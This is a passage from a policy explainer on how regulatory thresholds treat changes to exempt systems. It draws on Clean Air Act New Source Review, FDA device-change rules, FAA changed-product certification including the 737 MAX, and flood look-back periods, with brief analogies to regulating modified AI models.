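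The evidence of control was strong. EES Coke had no employees or bank account of its own, and it could not make capital expenditures of any size without a parent company's approval. Staff of another DTE subsidiary made the final decision to apply for the 2014 permit. In 2015 they also decided against installing equipment to remove sulfur from the gas, which the defendants estimated would have cost $165 million. Judge Gershwin Drain held DTE Energy and two of its other subsidiaries liable as operators. He reasoned that companies could otherwise use management contracts to escape the Act.

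Drain based the penalty on what the defendants had gained by not installing pollution controls on time. According to Sidley, he multiplied a benefit of about $70 million by 1.5 to deter others, then subtracted $5 million from the resulting $105 million because the companies had honestly believed that the state permit made their emissions lawful. The $100 million penalty was about a third of the statutory maximum. He added a one-dollar penalty for failing to meet reporting requirements that the state regulator had told EES Coke did not apply to it. He also ordered the defendants to apply for New Source Review permits and to provide $20 million for local air quality projects.

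DTE appealed in March 2026. A spokesperson told CBS News (*DTE Energy ordered to pay $100 million for Clean Air Act violation*) that the plant had always operated within the limits of a valid state permit. The company also said that the cost of pollution controls would probably force the plant to close. In July, Drain refused to suspend the permit order (*Opinion and Order Denying Without Prejudice Defendants' Motion*, 2026), noting that it required only permit applications at this stage, which the defendants themselves estimated would cost $150,000 to $200,000.

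The Justice Department has asked the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Michigan, to uphold the penalty (Lotshaw 2026, *Feds Urge 6th Circ. To Affirm $100M DTE Clean Air Act Penalty*). DTE's lawyers also object that the $20 million would benefit thousands of people who never sued (Blitchok and Tavares 2026, *DTE Energy attacks $100 million fine for Zug Island pollution on appeal*). As of late October, three judges were due to hear the appeal in December (Batcheller 2026, *EPA, DTE Energy spar over Zug Island pollution*). EES Coke has meanwhile applied for a new air permit, and Michigan regulators were reviewing the application in November (Tavares 2026, *State reviews Zug Island coke plant's air quality permit application*).

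### Building before the permit

New Source Review requires a permit before construction, partly because regulators find it hard to refuse one after the owner has spent the money. In a 1978 memorandum, EPA staff worried about being left with a "white elephant", a finished part of a project standing idle. The agency also warned in 1996 that companies with "equity in the ground" could pressure the officials deciding their permits. Its existing policy therefore bars an owner from laying foundations or underground pipes for polluting equipment before getting the permit.

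In May 2026 the EPA proposed to relax this by letting owners build parts that emit nothing, such as concrete pads, utility connections and some buildings, while waiting for a permit. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), the Attorneys General of Illinois, California and other states objected that modern plants are integrated designs and that a company could put up most of one before any review. They also argued that the EPA's wish to speed up AI data centres has no bearing on what the statute means. Under the proposal, owners could have invested more by the time a regulator decides what controls to require, though the same changes would still count as modifications.

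### What an emissions test catches, and its price

A cost trigger would almost certainly have missed the Zug Island change. Removing a limit from a permit costs very little compared with building a new coke plant, so EES Coke would have been far below the 50 percent threshold in the EPA's reconstruction rule. Duke's boiler tubes were also cheap compared with a new power station. An emissions test can catch changes like these without covering expensive changes that don't affect pollution.

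The emissions trigger also does not apply to an owner who rebuilds an old plant over many years while keeping its emissions at their old level, which may be many times what a new plant could lawfully emit. New Source Review can therefore prevent an exempt plant's emissions from rising without ever requiring the owner to reduce them. Legislators who want exemptions to end eventually also need a cost trigger or an end date.

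The test is also hard to apply. Officials can usually determine a cost ratio before work starts, but under New Source Review the owner has to forecast emissions several years ahead and separate the project's effect from everything else that might change. The government may challenge that forecast much later. Even regulators can get it wrong, as Michigan's apparently did when they approved the 2014 permit.

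The plant keeps running while the parties argue. EES Coke's emissions remained above the significance threshold after the EPA's notice in 2020, and Drain ruled in 2026, more than eleven years after the state issued the permit. Duke's case took even longer. The company settled for a civil penalty of less than $1 million in 2015, fifteen years after the government sued. By then it had closed most of the units at issue.

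## Risk and purpose triggers: changed medical devices

An emissions test suits New Source Review because engineers can measure the harmful pollutants in tons. Medical devices can hurt people in far more ways. A stent can tear a duct, a laboratory analyser can miss an infection, and an infusion pump's alarm can fail to sound. No single quantity covers all these harms, so device law describes its two triggers in words, one based on the risk a change creates and the other on the device's purpose.

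### Devices on sale before 1976

Until 1976, companies in the United States could sell most new medical devices without prior review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Medical Device Amendments of that year introduced such reviews, but let devices on sale before 28 May 1976 stay on the market. The FDA can later demand full proof of safety and effectiveness for the riskiest of these devices, but their makers may keep selling them until it does.

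A new device of moderate risk usually needs clearance under section 510(k) of the federal food, drug and device statute. The FDA clears the device if the maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. Competitors could therefore enter the market by matching a pre-1976 device, which reduced the advantage that grandfather clauses usually give to existing firms. The highest-risk new devices need premarket approval, a much more demanding review.

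Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a maker that changes an old device must submit it for review in a new 510(k) if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a "major change or modification in the intended use". The same rule covers changes to devices the FDA has cleared since 1976.

The word "could" makes the risk trigger broad. Under FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a manufacturer must submit if its risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, good or bad, even if the device then passes all its routine tests.

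The maker cannot sell the changed version until the FDA clears it. But the maker only has to show substantial equivalence, which is less demanding than raising a whole house under the flood rule. Makers can't amend an existing 510(k), so each change that reaches the trigger needs a new one. The FDA offers a shorter form, the Special 510(k), for some changes that do not alter the device's intended use or fundamental technology.

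### The FDA's questions about a change

The maker first asks whether it intends the change to make the device significantly safer or more effective. If so, it probably needs a new 510(k) and can stop there. Otherwise, it works through separate questions about labelling, technology and materials, any of which can lead to a new submission.

The labelling questions mostly concern purpose. A maker probably needs a new 510(k) to market a device for another disease or to sell a prescription device over the counter, but probably not to drop one of three cleared uses.

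For technology, the maker first checks whether the change affects how the device is controlled, the principle it works on or the type of energy it uses. Such changes usually need a new submission. Replacing mains power with an internal battery is one example. For other design changes, the maker considers in turn:

- whether the change significantly affects how people use the device;
- whether it creates a new risk or significantly alters an existing one;
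- whether the maker needs clinical data to check the new design;
- whether routine testing produces anything unexpected.

In one FDA example, a maker of biliary stents, small tubes that hold a bile duct open, adds a diameter between the smallest and largest the FDA has cleared. The new stent needs no new 510(k) because an earlier submission had shown that those two extremes were the riskiest sizes. A stent 2 mm wider than the cleared range would need one because it could rupture the duct.

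A change that goes outside the cleared range doesn't always require a new submission. In another example, a urinary catheter several millimetres longer than the cleared versions doesn't need one, since the extra length hardly affects the risk. But a catheter so narrow that it works only in children does. A limit set only in millimetres couldn't separate these cases, because the narrower diameter turns an adult device into a paediatric one even though the maker hasn't changed the label.

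The baseline for judging a change is the version the FDA most recently cleared, or the pre-1976 device if the FDA has never cleared a later version. This limits how far a device can drift through small changes.

### Four questions for software

The agency's companion guidance, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), has a shorter sequence:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity?
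2. Does it only return the device to the specification of the cleared version?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm, or the safeguards against one?
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance connected with the intended use?

A yes to either of the first two questions usually means that no new 510(k) is needed. A yes to the third or fourth usually means that one is needed, unless the cleared device already has effective safeguards against the risk.

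For the second question, the baseline is a written specification. The FDA describes two laboratory analysers whose software wrongly merges new records with old ones. In one, the cause is a coding error, so the correction only brings the device back to its specification. In the other, the cause is a badly worded requirement, so the maker has to change the specification as well as the code and must go on to the third question.

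A surgical robot illustrates the third question. The robot stops moving if its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount, and false alarms interrupt surgery. If the maker relaxes the limit, so that the instrument's tip can travel further before the robot stops, it needs a new 510(k), even if its own analysis finds the extra movement safe. If the maker instead reduces false alarms by calculating the movement more accurately, and the tip stays within the old limit, the maker can move on to the fourth question.

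For the fourth, the FDA compares two changes that make a laboratory analyser faster. One lets it process 20 percent more samples by giving each sample less time to react with the test chemicals. This could alter the results, so the maker needs a new 510(k). The other gains 5 percent by removing delays as the machine moves samples into position, and doesn't need one. The decision depends on whether the change could affect the results, not on the size of the gain. A 20 percent gain from better sample handling would presumably not need a new 510(k) either, while even a small cut in reaction time might.

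Good test results may not be enough to avoid a new 510(k). The FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need one even when the maker claims the same performance and risks as before.

### Old devices in Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation took effect on 26 May 2021, replacing older directives. Under Article 120, devices certified under those directives can stay on sale until the end of 2027 if they are in the highest-risk class or are among many types of implants, and until the end of 2028 otherwise. The exemption is partial, since makers of these "legacy devices" must already follow the new rules on monitoring devices after sale and reporting incidents.

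A maker loses the extra time if it makes a significant change in a device's design or intended purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023) interprets that phrase. The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance is not legally binding. But in August 2026 the consultancy OpenRegulatory's page *MDCG 2020-3* (2026) still presented the 2023 revision as the working test.

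MDCG's flowchart takes the maker through changes of purpose, design, software, materials and sterilisation. One "significant" result at any stage ends the exemption. Narrowing a device's purpose is not significant, but selling a professional device to laypeople is. These are some of the software examples:

| Change to the software | Significant? |
|---|---|
| Fixing a bug to restore the original specification | No |
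| Reducing delays in the software's response | No |
| Installing a routine update to Windows or Android | No |
| Moving from Linux to Windows | Yes |
| Replacing a keyboard with a touchscreen | Yes |
| Replacing input the user had to give with an automatic control loop | Yes |
| Adding a wireless link to a glucose monitor | Yes |

The changes marked "No" keep the exemption only if they don't worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The changes marked "Yes" end it without any such assessment, so a maker could lose the exemption by installing a touchscreen that reduces typing errors. A list like this is easier to apply than the FDA's risk assessment, but it follows risk less closely.

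MDCG also words its test for algorithms in two ways. In the flowchart, any "change of an algorithm" is significant. In the accompanying text, only a change that may alter the diagnosis or therapy is significant, and an algorithm change that alters neither is given as an example of a non-significant change. The narrower reading makes more sense, since almost any software update changes an algorithm. Retraining an AI model that reads scans would probably be significant under either reading, because it could change diagnoses.

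The consequence is harsher than in the United States. Nobody can issue a new certificate under the old directives, so the changed device must meet the full Regulation before the maker can sell it.

### Relying on the maker's judgement

These tests can distinguish changes that a cost or size limit would treat alike. The FDA points out that a 1 mm change in the width of an endoscope's working channel is more likely to matter than a 1 mm change in the instrument's length. An engineer who knows the device can see why, but writing a formula that covered every such case in advance would be very hard.

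The disadvantage is that the FDA and device makers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently, as the agency acknowledges. The maker also decides first whether a change needs a submission, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. If it decides that none is needed, it records its reasons in its own files and can start selling the changed device. Otherwise, it has to prepare a submission and wait.

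European makers must also justify their decisions, but for most legacy devices a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies devices) checks the change before release or during its regular surveillance. It can also confirm in writing that a change is not significant. This gives the maker more certainty and leaves less to its judgement.

Guidance on such broad wording can matter as much as the regulation itself. In 2011 the FDA issued a draft to replace its 1997 guidance on device changes. According to Sidley (2017), manufacturers claimed that the draft would increase submissions exponentially, and Congress forced the agency to withdraw it in 2012. The FDA did not replace the 1997 guidance until 2017, when it stated that it intended no significant change of policy. The manufacturers may have exaggerated, but the fight makes sense only if both sides expected new guidance to change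 what manufacturers did, even though the regulation had stayed the same.

### Predetermined change plans

A company that makes AI software for reading scans may want to retrain its model every few months. Each retraining could significantly affect the model's accuracy, so the ordinary rule might require a new 510(k) every time. A predetermined change plan lets the FDA review a set of future changes in advance, so the company can make them without a new submission for each.

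Congress authorised these plans in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device statute. According to Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance*, the section covers both devices that need premarket approval and those that need a 510(k). In a presentation, the FDA described the section as "self-executing", so makers could submit plans without waiting for new regulations. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its current advice for AI devices, recommends that a plan have three parts.

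The first part describes the modifications. According to Healthcare Dive, the maker should describe specific changes that it can test and say whether it will install them automatically. All the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes and how the maker will control the risks.

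Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans of adults. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on scans from more hospitals. Under the protocol, the company must test each new version on scans it has not used for training. The new version must detect at least 90 percent of strokes and wrongly flag no more than 10 percent of healthy scans.

| New version | Strokes detected | Healthy scans flagged | Result |
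|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on more adult scans | 93% | 8% | The company can release it under the plan |
| Retrained on more adult scans | 95% | 14% | The company cannot release it under the plan |
| Retrained to read children's scans | 94% | 7% | The company needs a new 510(k) |

The version in the second row detects the most strokes, and some hospitals might prefer it, but it fails one of the tests the FDA accepted. The company can retrain it again or seek FDA clearance through a new submission. The version for children passes both tests, but the plan doesn't cover a new group of patients.

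When a change falls outside the plan, the maker follows the ordinary rule. A minor correction may need only a note in the file, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. The guidance includes a flowchart for making this decision (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

With a plan, the FDA and the maker agree before the change on what the new version must achieve, so the maker no longer has to decide alone whether an effect is "significant". But the maker still runs the tests, and a plan can cover only changes that somebody foresaw. It is unclear how widely makers use these plans, since the FDA's guidance page gives no count of devices that have one. The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for changes planned in advance.

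Plans are little help to the maker of a grandfathered device. The FDA reviews a plan only as part of a marketing submission, and a pre-1976 device that has never changed significantly has never needed a submission. To get a plan approved, the maker would have to put the device through the review it is exempt from.

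## Graduated duties: the changed product rule for aircraft

An old aircraft design can lose its exemption one part at a time, whereas in Europe an old medical device that changes significantly must meet the new Regulation in full.

Before a manufacturer can sell a new aircraft model in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA judges the design against the safety rules in force on the day the manufacturer applied, because engineers would struggle to complete a design if the requirements for wiring or seats kept changing while they worked. For an airliner, the manufacturer has five years to finish before it has to meet newer rules.

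Those rules continue to apply to the type after approval, so a manufacturer can keep building the same design for decades while the rules for new designs become stricter. But the FAA can still order owners to correct a specific danger, and it sometimes adds a newer standard to the operating rules for airlines, which must then meet it even for old types.

### Changing an approved design

A manufacturer that wants to make a major change to its own aircraft usually applies for an amended type certificate. Anyone else needs a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to another company's design. An engineering firm might hold a supplemental certificate for fitting cargo doors to old Boeing airliners, while Boeing keeps the original certificate. The FAA applies the same test to both kinds of applicant.

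An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations generally let applicants for a design change choose between the rules in the original certificate and the current ones. The FAA reversed this default in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and making more changes to old ones. Applicants must now meet the rules in force when they apply for the change, unless they qualify for an exception. Their duties depend on how extensive the change is. The examples below come from the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply.

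| Change | Examples for airliners | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Moving the wing from the top of the fuselage to the bottom; changing the number of engines | Current rules for the whole aircraft, under a new type certificate |
| Significant | Lengthening the cabin; raising the design weight by more than 10 percent | Current rules for the change and the areas it affects, with exceptions |
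| Not significant | Installing a new interior in a cabin of the same length; replacing steel brakes with carbon ones | Existing rules, if they are adequate for the change |

The first row comes from section 21.19, published as eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2026). A company needs a new certificate if its change is so extensive that the FAA must carry out a "substantially complete investigation" of the design. In practice, this means that most of the tests and calculations behind the old approval no longer apply. For example, moving an aircraft's wing changes how it flies and carries loads.

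Section 21.101 covers the other two rows. Under eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2026), a change is automatically significant in any of these cases:

- The aircraft no longer has the same general configuration, for example because a modifier has cut a large cargo door into the main deck.
- The principles of construction have changed, for example because composite material has replaced metal in the main structure.
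- The assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, for example because a land aircraft will now operate from water.

The third test depends on what the FAA assumed when it approved the original design. Adding a touchscreen to the cockpit typically leaves those assumptions valid, but adding voice controls probably would not.

The FAA applies these tests to the aircraft as a whole, so the same work can count differently in different projects. A redesigned cabin floor is not significant by itself, but is significant as part of a cargo conversion. The applicant groups changes that depend on one another. If an airliner needs a longer fuselage, a higher weight limit and more thrust to carry more passengers, those changes form one group. A cockpit upgrade installed at the same time has a different purpose, so the FAA judges it separately. The applicant proposes a classification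 for each group, but the FAA makes the final decision. By contrast, a medical device maker often decides on its own that it does not need to submit a change.

Under the circular, the importance of a new safety rule cannot make a change significant. A manufacturer could therefore make small changes to other parts of an old design for years without having to add a vital protection it lacks. The FAA can still require newer standards when the old ones are inadequate for the change itself. For example, if a company installs flight-critical electronic displays in an aircraft whose original rules did not cover lightning, the displays must meet current lightning rules.

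### Exceptions within a significant change

Even after a significant change, areas that the change does not affect stay under their old rules. A change can affect an area without altering it. For example, lengthening the cabin may slow an emergency evacuation, and adding a fuel tank may affect how the crew reads the fuel level in the old tanks. The FAA counts an area as affected if the applicant has to show again that the area complies.

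Affected areas must meet current rules unless doing so would add little safety or would be impractical. An applicant can use the first exception if the existing design is already about as safe as the new rule would make it. The applicant can show this with the aircraft's service record, for example, but a good record does not help if the FAA wrote the new rule to correct a fault in that design.

The second exception weighs the cost of meeting a newer rule against the safety gained. The applicant cannot rely on being a small company or on the expense of redoing its drawings. In one FAA example, a manufacturer lengthens an airliner by 20 feet and gives it new landing gear, which will throw up debris in a different pattern. The manufacturer asks to keep the old fuel tank access covers, although a newer rule requires covers that resist impact and fire.

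The FAA counts two relevant accidents in 200 million departures. The manufacturer expects to build more than 2,000 of these aircraft, each flying five times a day. That comes to about 3.65 million departures a year, which would produce roughly one accident every 27 years at the historical rate. Better covers would cost little, so the FAA requires them.

### Converting an airliner into a freighter

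Suppose an engineering firm wants to convert an old passenger airliner into a freighter. The firm doesn't hold the airliner's type certificate, so it applies for a supplemental one. It will cut a cargo door into the fuselage, redesign the floor and install a barrier to stop cargo from sliding into the cockpit in a crash. It also plans to fit new radios.

The firm first identifies the exact version of the aircraft it is changing. The FAA then checks whether the conversion needs a new type certificate. It does not, because the wings, engines and tail stay the same and most of the old evidence about them still applies. The firm could accept current rules for everything the conversion affects and skip the remaining classification, but it wants some older rules to keep applying.

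It groups the door, floor and barrier as one change and treats the radios as another. The FAA classifies the conversion as significant, since it alters the general configuration and the assumption that the cabin would carry passengers. Next, the firm lists the areas the conversion affects and the rule it proposes for each. Here is a simplified result:

| Part of the aircraft | Effect of the project | Rules that apply |
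|---|---|---|
| Cargo door and surrounding fuselage | Changed | Current |
| Fire protection in the new cargo area | Changed | Current |
| Floor strength after sudden pressure loss | Changed | Older rule, under the impracticality exception |
| Engines | Not affected | Existing |
| Radios | Separate change, not significant | Existing, if adequate |

The entry for the floor follows an example in the FAA's circular. If a door fails in flight, air rushes out of one compartment, and the pressure in the next can break the structure between them. The original aircraft could withstand a hole of 1.1 square feet. A newer rule requires this type to withstand a hole of 5.74 square feet, which would mean major work on the floor beams. With the reinforcements the applicant already plans, the converted aircraft can withstand a hole of 3.65 square feet at the front and 2.65 at the back.

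The FAA describes this as nearly full compliance and accepts the older rule on hole size. That is generous, because the back can withstand a hole less than half the size the newer rule requires. In this example, there were four accidents in 200 million departures, and the applicant expects 2,000 aircraft to make two flights a day each. That works out to about one accident every 34 years, close to the figure for the fuel tank covers. The FAA reached the opposite result largely because floor beams cost much more to change than access covers, and the conversion had already strengthened the floor.

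Finally, the FAA checks that the mix of old and new rules is adequate for the converted aircraft. If it is, and the firm shows that the design complies, the FAA can issue the supplemental certificate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. The 737 MAX is the fourth generation, and its changes included new engines, a reshaped tail section and new flight-control software. The FAA approved it in March 2017 through an amended type certificate. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

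After the second crash, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel found that the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012, the year Boeing applied for certification. The certificate listed exceptions to about 40 regulations.

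Boeing met only parts of the newest rule on cockpit alerts. The parts that did not apply included a requirement to limit false alarms and give pilots a way to silence those caused by a fault. On both accident flights, a false reading set off a stall warning that distracted the crew as they struggled to control the aircraft.

Another newer rule requires designers to show that pilots can safely use cockpit systems, individually and in combination. The certificate suggested that this rule covered the whole aircraft, but JATR found that Boeing had applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify the software at the centre of the crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), as needing to comply, and nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it.

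MCAS tilted part of the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It relied on a single sensor to measure this angle, and the FAA's later review listed this reliance first among the safety issues. Boeing had kept the sensing system from the previous generation, and MCAS did not affect how that system worked, so the rule treated the system as neither a changed area nor an affected one. But a wrong reading could make MCAS push the nose down unnecessarily. JATR concluded from preliminary accident information that both crashes appeared to involve this interaction. It recommended that applicants also examine "areas affecting a change".

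According to the panel, Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a version of the existing 737. The rule had worked well for separate changes but had dealt poorly with their cumulative effects, the interactions between systems and the role of the crew. Boeing had presented its changes one by one, and separate FAA groups had each received only part of the information about MCAS, which made its implications hard to see. The panel believed that if FAA specialists had known the full details, they would probably have demanded further analysis of how MCAS used the tail.

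JATR also criticised the guidance on when a company needs a new certificate. The guidance concentrates on large structural changes and does not count new software or a different role for the pilots as substantial. FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule, which does not define words such as "affect" and "material".

The partial exemption explains only part of what went wrong. It let Boeing keep an old alerting system, but MCAS was new to the 737, so Boeing could not rely on the 1967 rules when designing it. The latest version of the rule for assessing the safety of such systems already applied, though JATR considered that version outdated. Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would respond within four seconds, by which time the tail surface would have moved only about one degree. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond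 to abnormal events than the FAA assumed in its guidance. Applying for a new type certificate would have brought in the modern rules on alerts but would not by itself have corrected Boeing's assumption about response times.

### The 2020 Act and the remaining MAX models

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying any airliner without a modern crew alerting system. As the deadline approached, the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still uncertified. Boeing argued that pilots who flew several MAX models would be safer if all of them had the same alerting system. Congress waived the requirement, according to Shepardson and Catchpole in *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker*.

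The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, again through an amended type certificate, as Boeing (2026) announced. The agency had required changes to the aircraft's flight-control software, crew alerting and engine anti-ice system. It approved the MAX 10 on 20 October. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified under the Act's full requirements, though Congress had waived the requirement on alerts. The FAA had said that the MAX 10 would give pilots a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings.

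Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that approval of the MAX 10 also triggers new safety requirements across the MAX fleet. Boeing plans to introduce the model's improved system for measuring airflow angle throughout the MAX family. The changed product rule alone could not have achieved this, because it applies only when someone asks to change a design.

The Act also directed the FAA to improve how it approves changed aircraft. But in mid-August 2026 section 21.101 still covered only "the change and areas affected by the change", and its criteria for significance were unchanged. The FAA had last amended the section in February 2024, to add a reference to fuel-efficiency standards. Changing it may be slow partly because regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil use the same classification examples.

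### When parts can have separate rules

The FAA and JATR disagree about where an applicant's analysis should start. In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the FAA explained why it had recently replaced "changed product" with the narrower phrase now in section 21.101. It saw the rule's purpose as evaluating a change and its effects, without certifying the whole aircraft again. JATR understood the rule as requiring applicants to treat the whole aircraft as affected until they show otherwise.

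The FAA's approach works when engineers can trace what a change does. If an airline fits carbon brakes, engineers can identify the loads, temperatures and stopping distances that will differ, and they have no reason to retest the cabin windows. The airline gets better brakes without paying to modernise unrelated equipment. The flood rule gives owners a much stronger reason to put off improvements than the FAA's rule does, because it requires them to raise the entire house.

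It works badly when a new part relies on an old one, as MCAS relied on the sensor, or when pilots have to respond together to systems that engineers assessed separately. A crew facing several alarms at once has to work out which one matters, even if every alarm works as designed. JATR's approach would catch more of these interactions, but applicants would have to do more work to show that parts are unaffected. To limit this work, the panel proposed making the depth of the analysis proportional to the change's effect on the whole aircraft.

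Another problem with the impracticality exception is that it becomes easier to justify as a design ages, because an outdated design costs more to update. The 737 still had the basic electronic layout of the 1960s, with separate computers for separate functions, and JATR found that some modern safety features were impractical to add. JATR observed that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when a design had become too old to support current safety standards, and recommended that the agency develop some.

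A partial loss of exemption would be harder to apply to an AI model than to an aircraft, although the aircraft tests for configuration might help to classify changes in architecture. Fine-tuning can shift weights that the model uses for many tasks, so a developer who trains a model on medical questions cannot assume that its hacking ability is unaffected. The software around a model is easier to divide into parts. If a developer connects an exempt model to a web browser, a regulator could require new tests of what the model does online and leave its other exemptions in place. Those tests would have to cover the model and browser together, because the old weights would determine how the model used the browser.

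## Counting successive changes together

The panel that reviewed the 737 MAX found that the changed product rule worked well for separate changes but poorly for their cumulative effects. Any rule with a threshold has a similar weakness. An owner can divide one large change into several small ones that each stay below the threshold, and twenty years of ordinary improvements can have the same result even if the owner isn't trying to evade the rule.

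A regulator can count successive changes in three ways. Let B₀ be the system's size on the cut-off date, Bₙ its size after the nth change, and T the threshold. Size could mean output, emissions or training compute.

- **Each change alone:** the exemption ends if (Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁) / Bₙ₋₁ > T.
- **Sum over a period:** the exemption ends if the changes of the last few years add up to more than T times the size at the start of that period.
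- **Fixed baseline:** the exemption ends if (Bₙ − B₀) / B₀ > T.

Under the first method, each change raises the baseline against which the regulator measures the next. Suppose the threshold is one third, the fraction that European guidance on modified AI models applies to training compute. An owner could enlarge a system by 30 percent ten times without ever reaching the threshold, and the system would still be exempt at nearly fourteen times its original size (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8).

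| Counting rule | 30% added every year | 30% added every six years |
|---|---|---|
| Each change alone | Exemption never ends | Exemption never ends |
| Sum over five years | Ends at the second addition | Never ends |
| Fixed baseline | Ends at the second addition | Ends at the second addition |

Measuring each addition against the original size would slow the growth but not stop it. Ten additions, each equal to 30 percent of the original, would still make the system four times as large.

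With an effect trigger, the regulator also has to decide whether to allow netting, which means letting a reduction in one place cancel an increase in another. Input triggers mostly avoid this question because later changes don't reduce the amount an owner has already spent.

### Look-back periods in flood zones

The owner of the $200,000 house in the flood example lost the exemption by adding a $15,000 bathroom to a $90,000 renovation. Suppose the owner instead does the renovation first and applies for the bathroom a year later. In a community that tests each job alone, the exemption survives, because the renovation costs 45 percent of the house's value and the bathroom much less. The renovation has probably also raised that value, so the next job can cost more without ending the exemption. In a community with a five-year look-back, officials add the two jobs together, and the exemption ends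 because the total is 52.5 percent of the original value.

Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2025-190* (2025) prohibits local governments in the federal flood insurance programme from adopting or enforcing a look-back, which the act calls a "cumulative substantial improvement period". The governor signed the bill on 26 June 2025, according to the law firm Stearns Weaver. Officials can presumably still treat two permits as a single job, but they would have to show that both were for the same renovation.

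Most of the Florida act concerns recovery from hurricanes, and a look-back is harshest on people hit by storms twice. If two hurricanes in three years each do damage worth 30 percent of a house, the owner hasn't split up a project to evade the rule, but a five-year look-back would still require raising the house. But a house that has flooded twice in three years is one of the best candidates for raising. A look-back therefore makes much more sense if the purpose is to reduce flood damage than if it is only to catch evasion.

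### What counts as one project under New Source Review

The EPA groups changes mainly by how they relate to one another. Without such a test, EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) explains, a company could "carve up" a high-emitting project into several smaller ones and avoid a permit. The plant-wide count at step two doesn't prevent this, because it applies only if a project exceeds the threshold at step one. Four projects that each add 35 tons of sulfur dioxide would all fall below the 40-ton threshold and never reach step two, though together they would add 140 tons. If the four are counted as one project, it exceeds the threshold at step one.

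The EPA tried in 2006 to define a single project in its regulations, but found it too difficult to draw a clear line. Instead, EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2009) interpreted the existing wording to mean that owners should count changes together if they are "substantially related", technically or economically. A larger burner and the fan it needs to work would probably qualify. The agency proposed to revoke this interpretation in 2010 but decided in 2018 to keep it.

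The EPA does not treat two changes as related just because they happen at the same time. If they happen three or more years apart, it presumes they are unrelated, since they probably belong to different plans and budgets. It counts the time between the permits for the two changes or, if there are no permits, between the dates construction starts. Evidence that the company planned the work in phases can overcome the presumption.

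The EPA supported the three-year figure by noting that electric utilities schedule major turbine outages every four to five years. A utility that upgrades part of its plant at every outage therefore benefits from the presumption each time.

EPA had taken a much broader view of which changes to count together in a 1993 memorandum about a 3M research site in Minnesota. 3M's research projects might each have had their own plan and funding, but they all served the site's basic purpose of research and development, so EPA staff thought they should assess the expected research as a whole. The agency later decided that people could misapply this reasoning. EPA (2018) stated in a fact sheet that owners need not combine changes simply because the changes support a plant's overall purpose.

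Updates to an AI model raise the same problem as 3M's research. One team might train the model on programming, another on medicine and a third on longer reasoning, each with its own budget. Under the EPA's current reading, these would not count as one change just because they all aim to improve the model. But a regulator could argue that they are technically related, because each training run starts from the weights the previous run produced.

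### Three changes and a forty-ton threshold

Before 2018, the EPA's policy was to count only a project's emissions increases at step one. A memorandum that year, followed by a 2020 regulation known as the accounting rule, let owners subtract the project's decreases as well. Owners could already avoid review by splitting projects, and now they can also benefit from bundling an increase with a decrease.

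In a footnote to *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit used a hypothetical plant to explain the danger. The plant makes three changes, which alter its emissions by +30, +60 and −25 tons, and the threshold is 40 tons. The table applies if the plant makes no other changes and the decrease meets the conditions for step two.

| How the owner groups the changes | Step one | Step two | Permit needed? |
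|---|---|---|---|
| All three as one project | +65 | +65 | Yes |
| Three separate projects | +30, +60 and −25 | +65, counted when the owner makes the +60 change | Yes |
| +60 and −25 together, +30 separately | +35 and +30 | Not reached | No |

Emissions rise by 65 tons in every row, but the owner in the last row needs no permit. The grouping in that row is lawful only if the second and third changes are one project and the first is separate from it.

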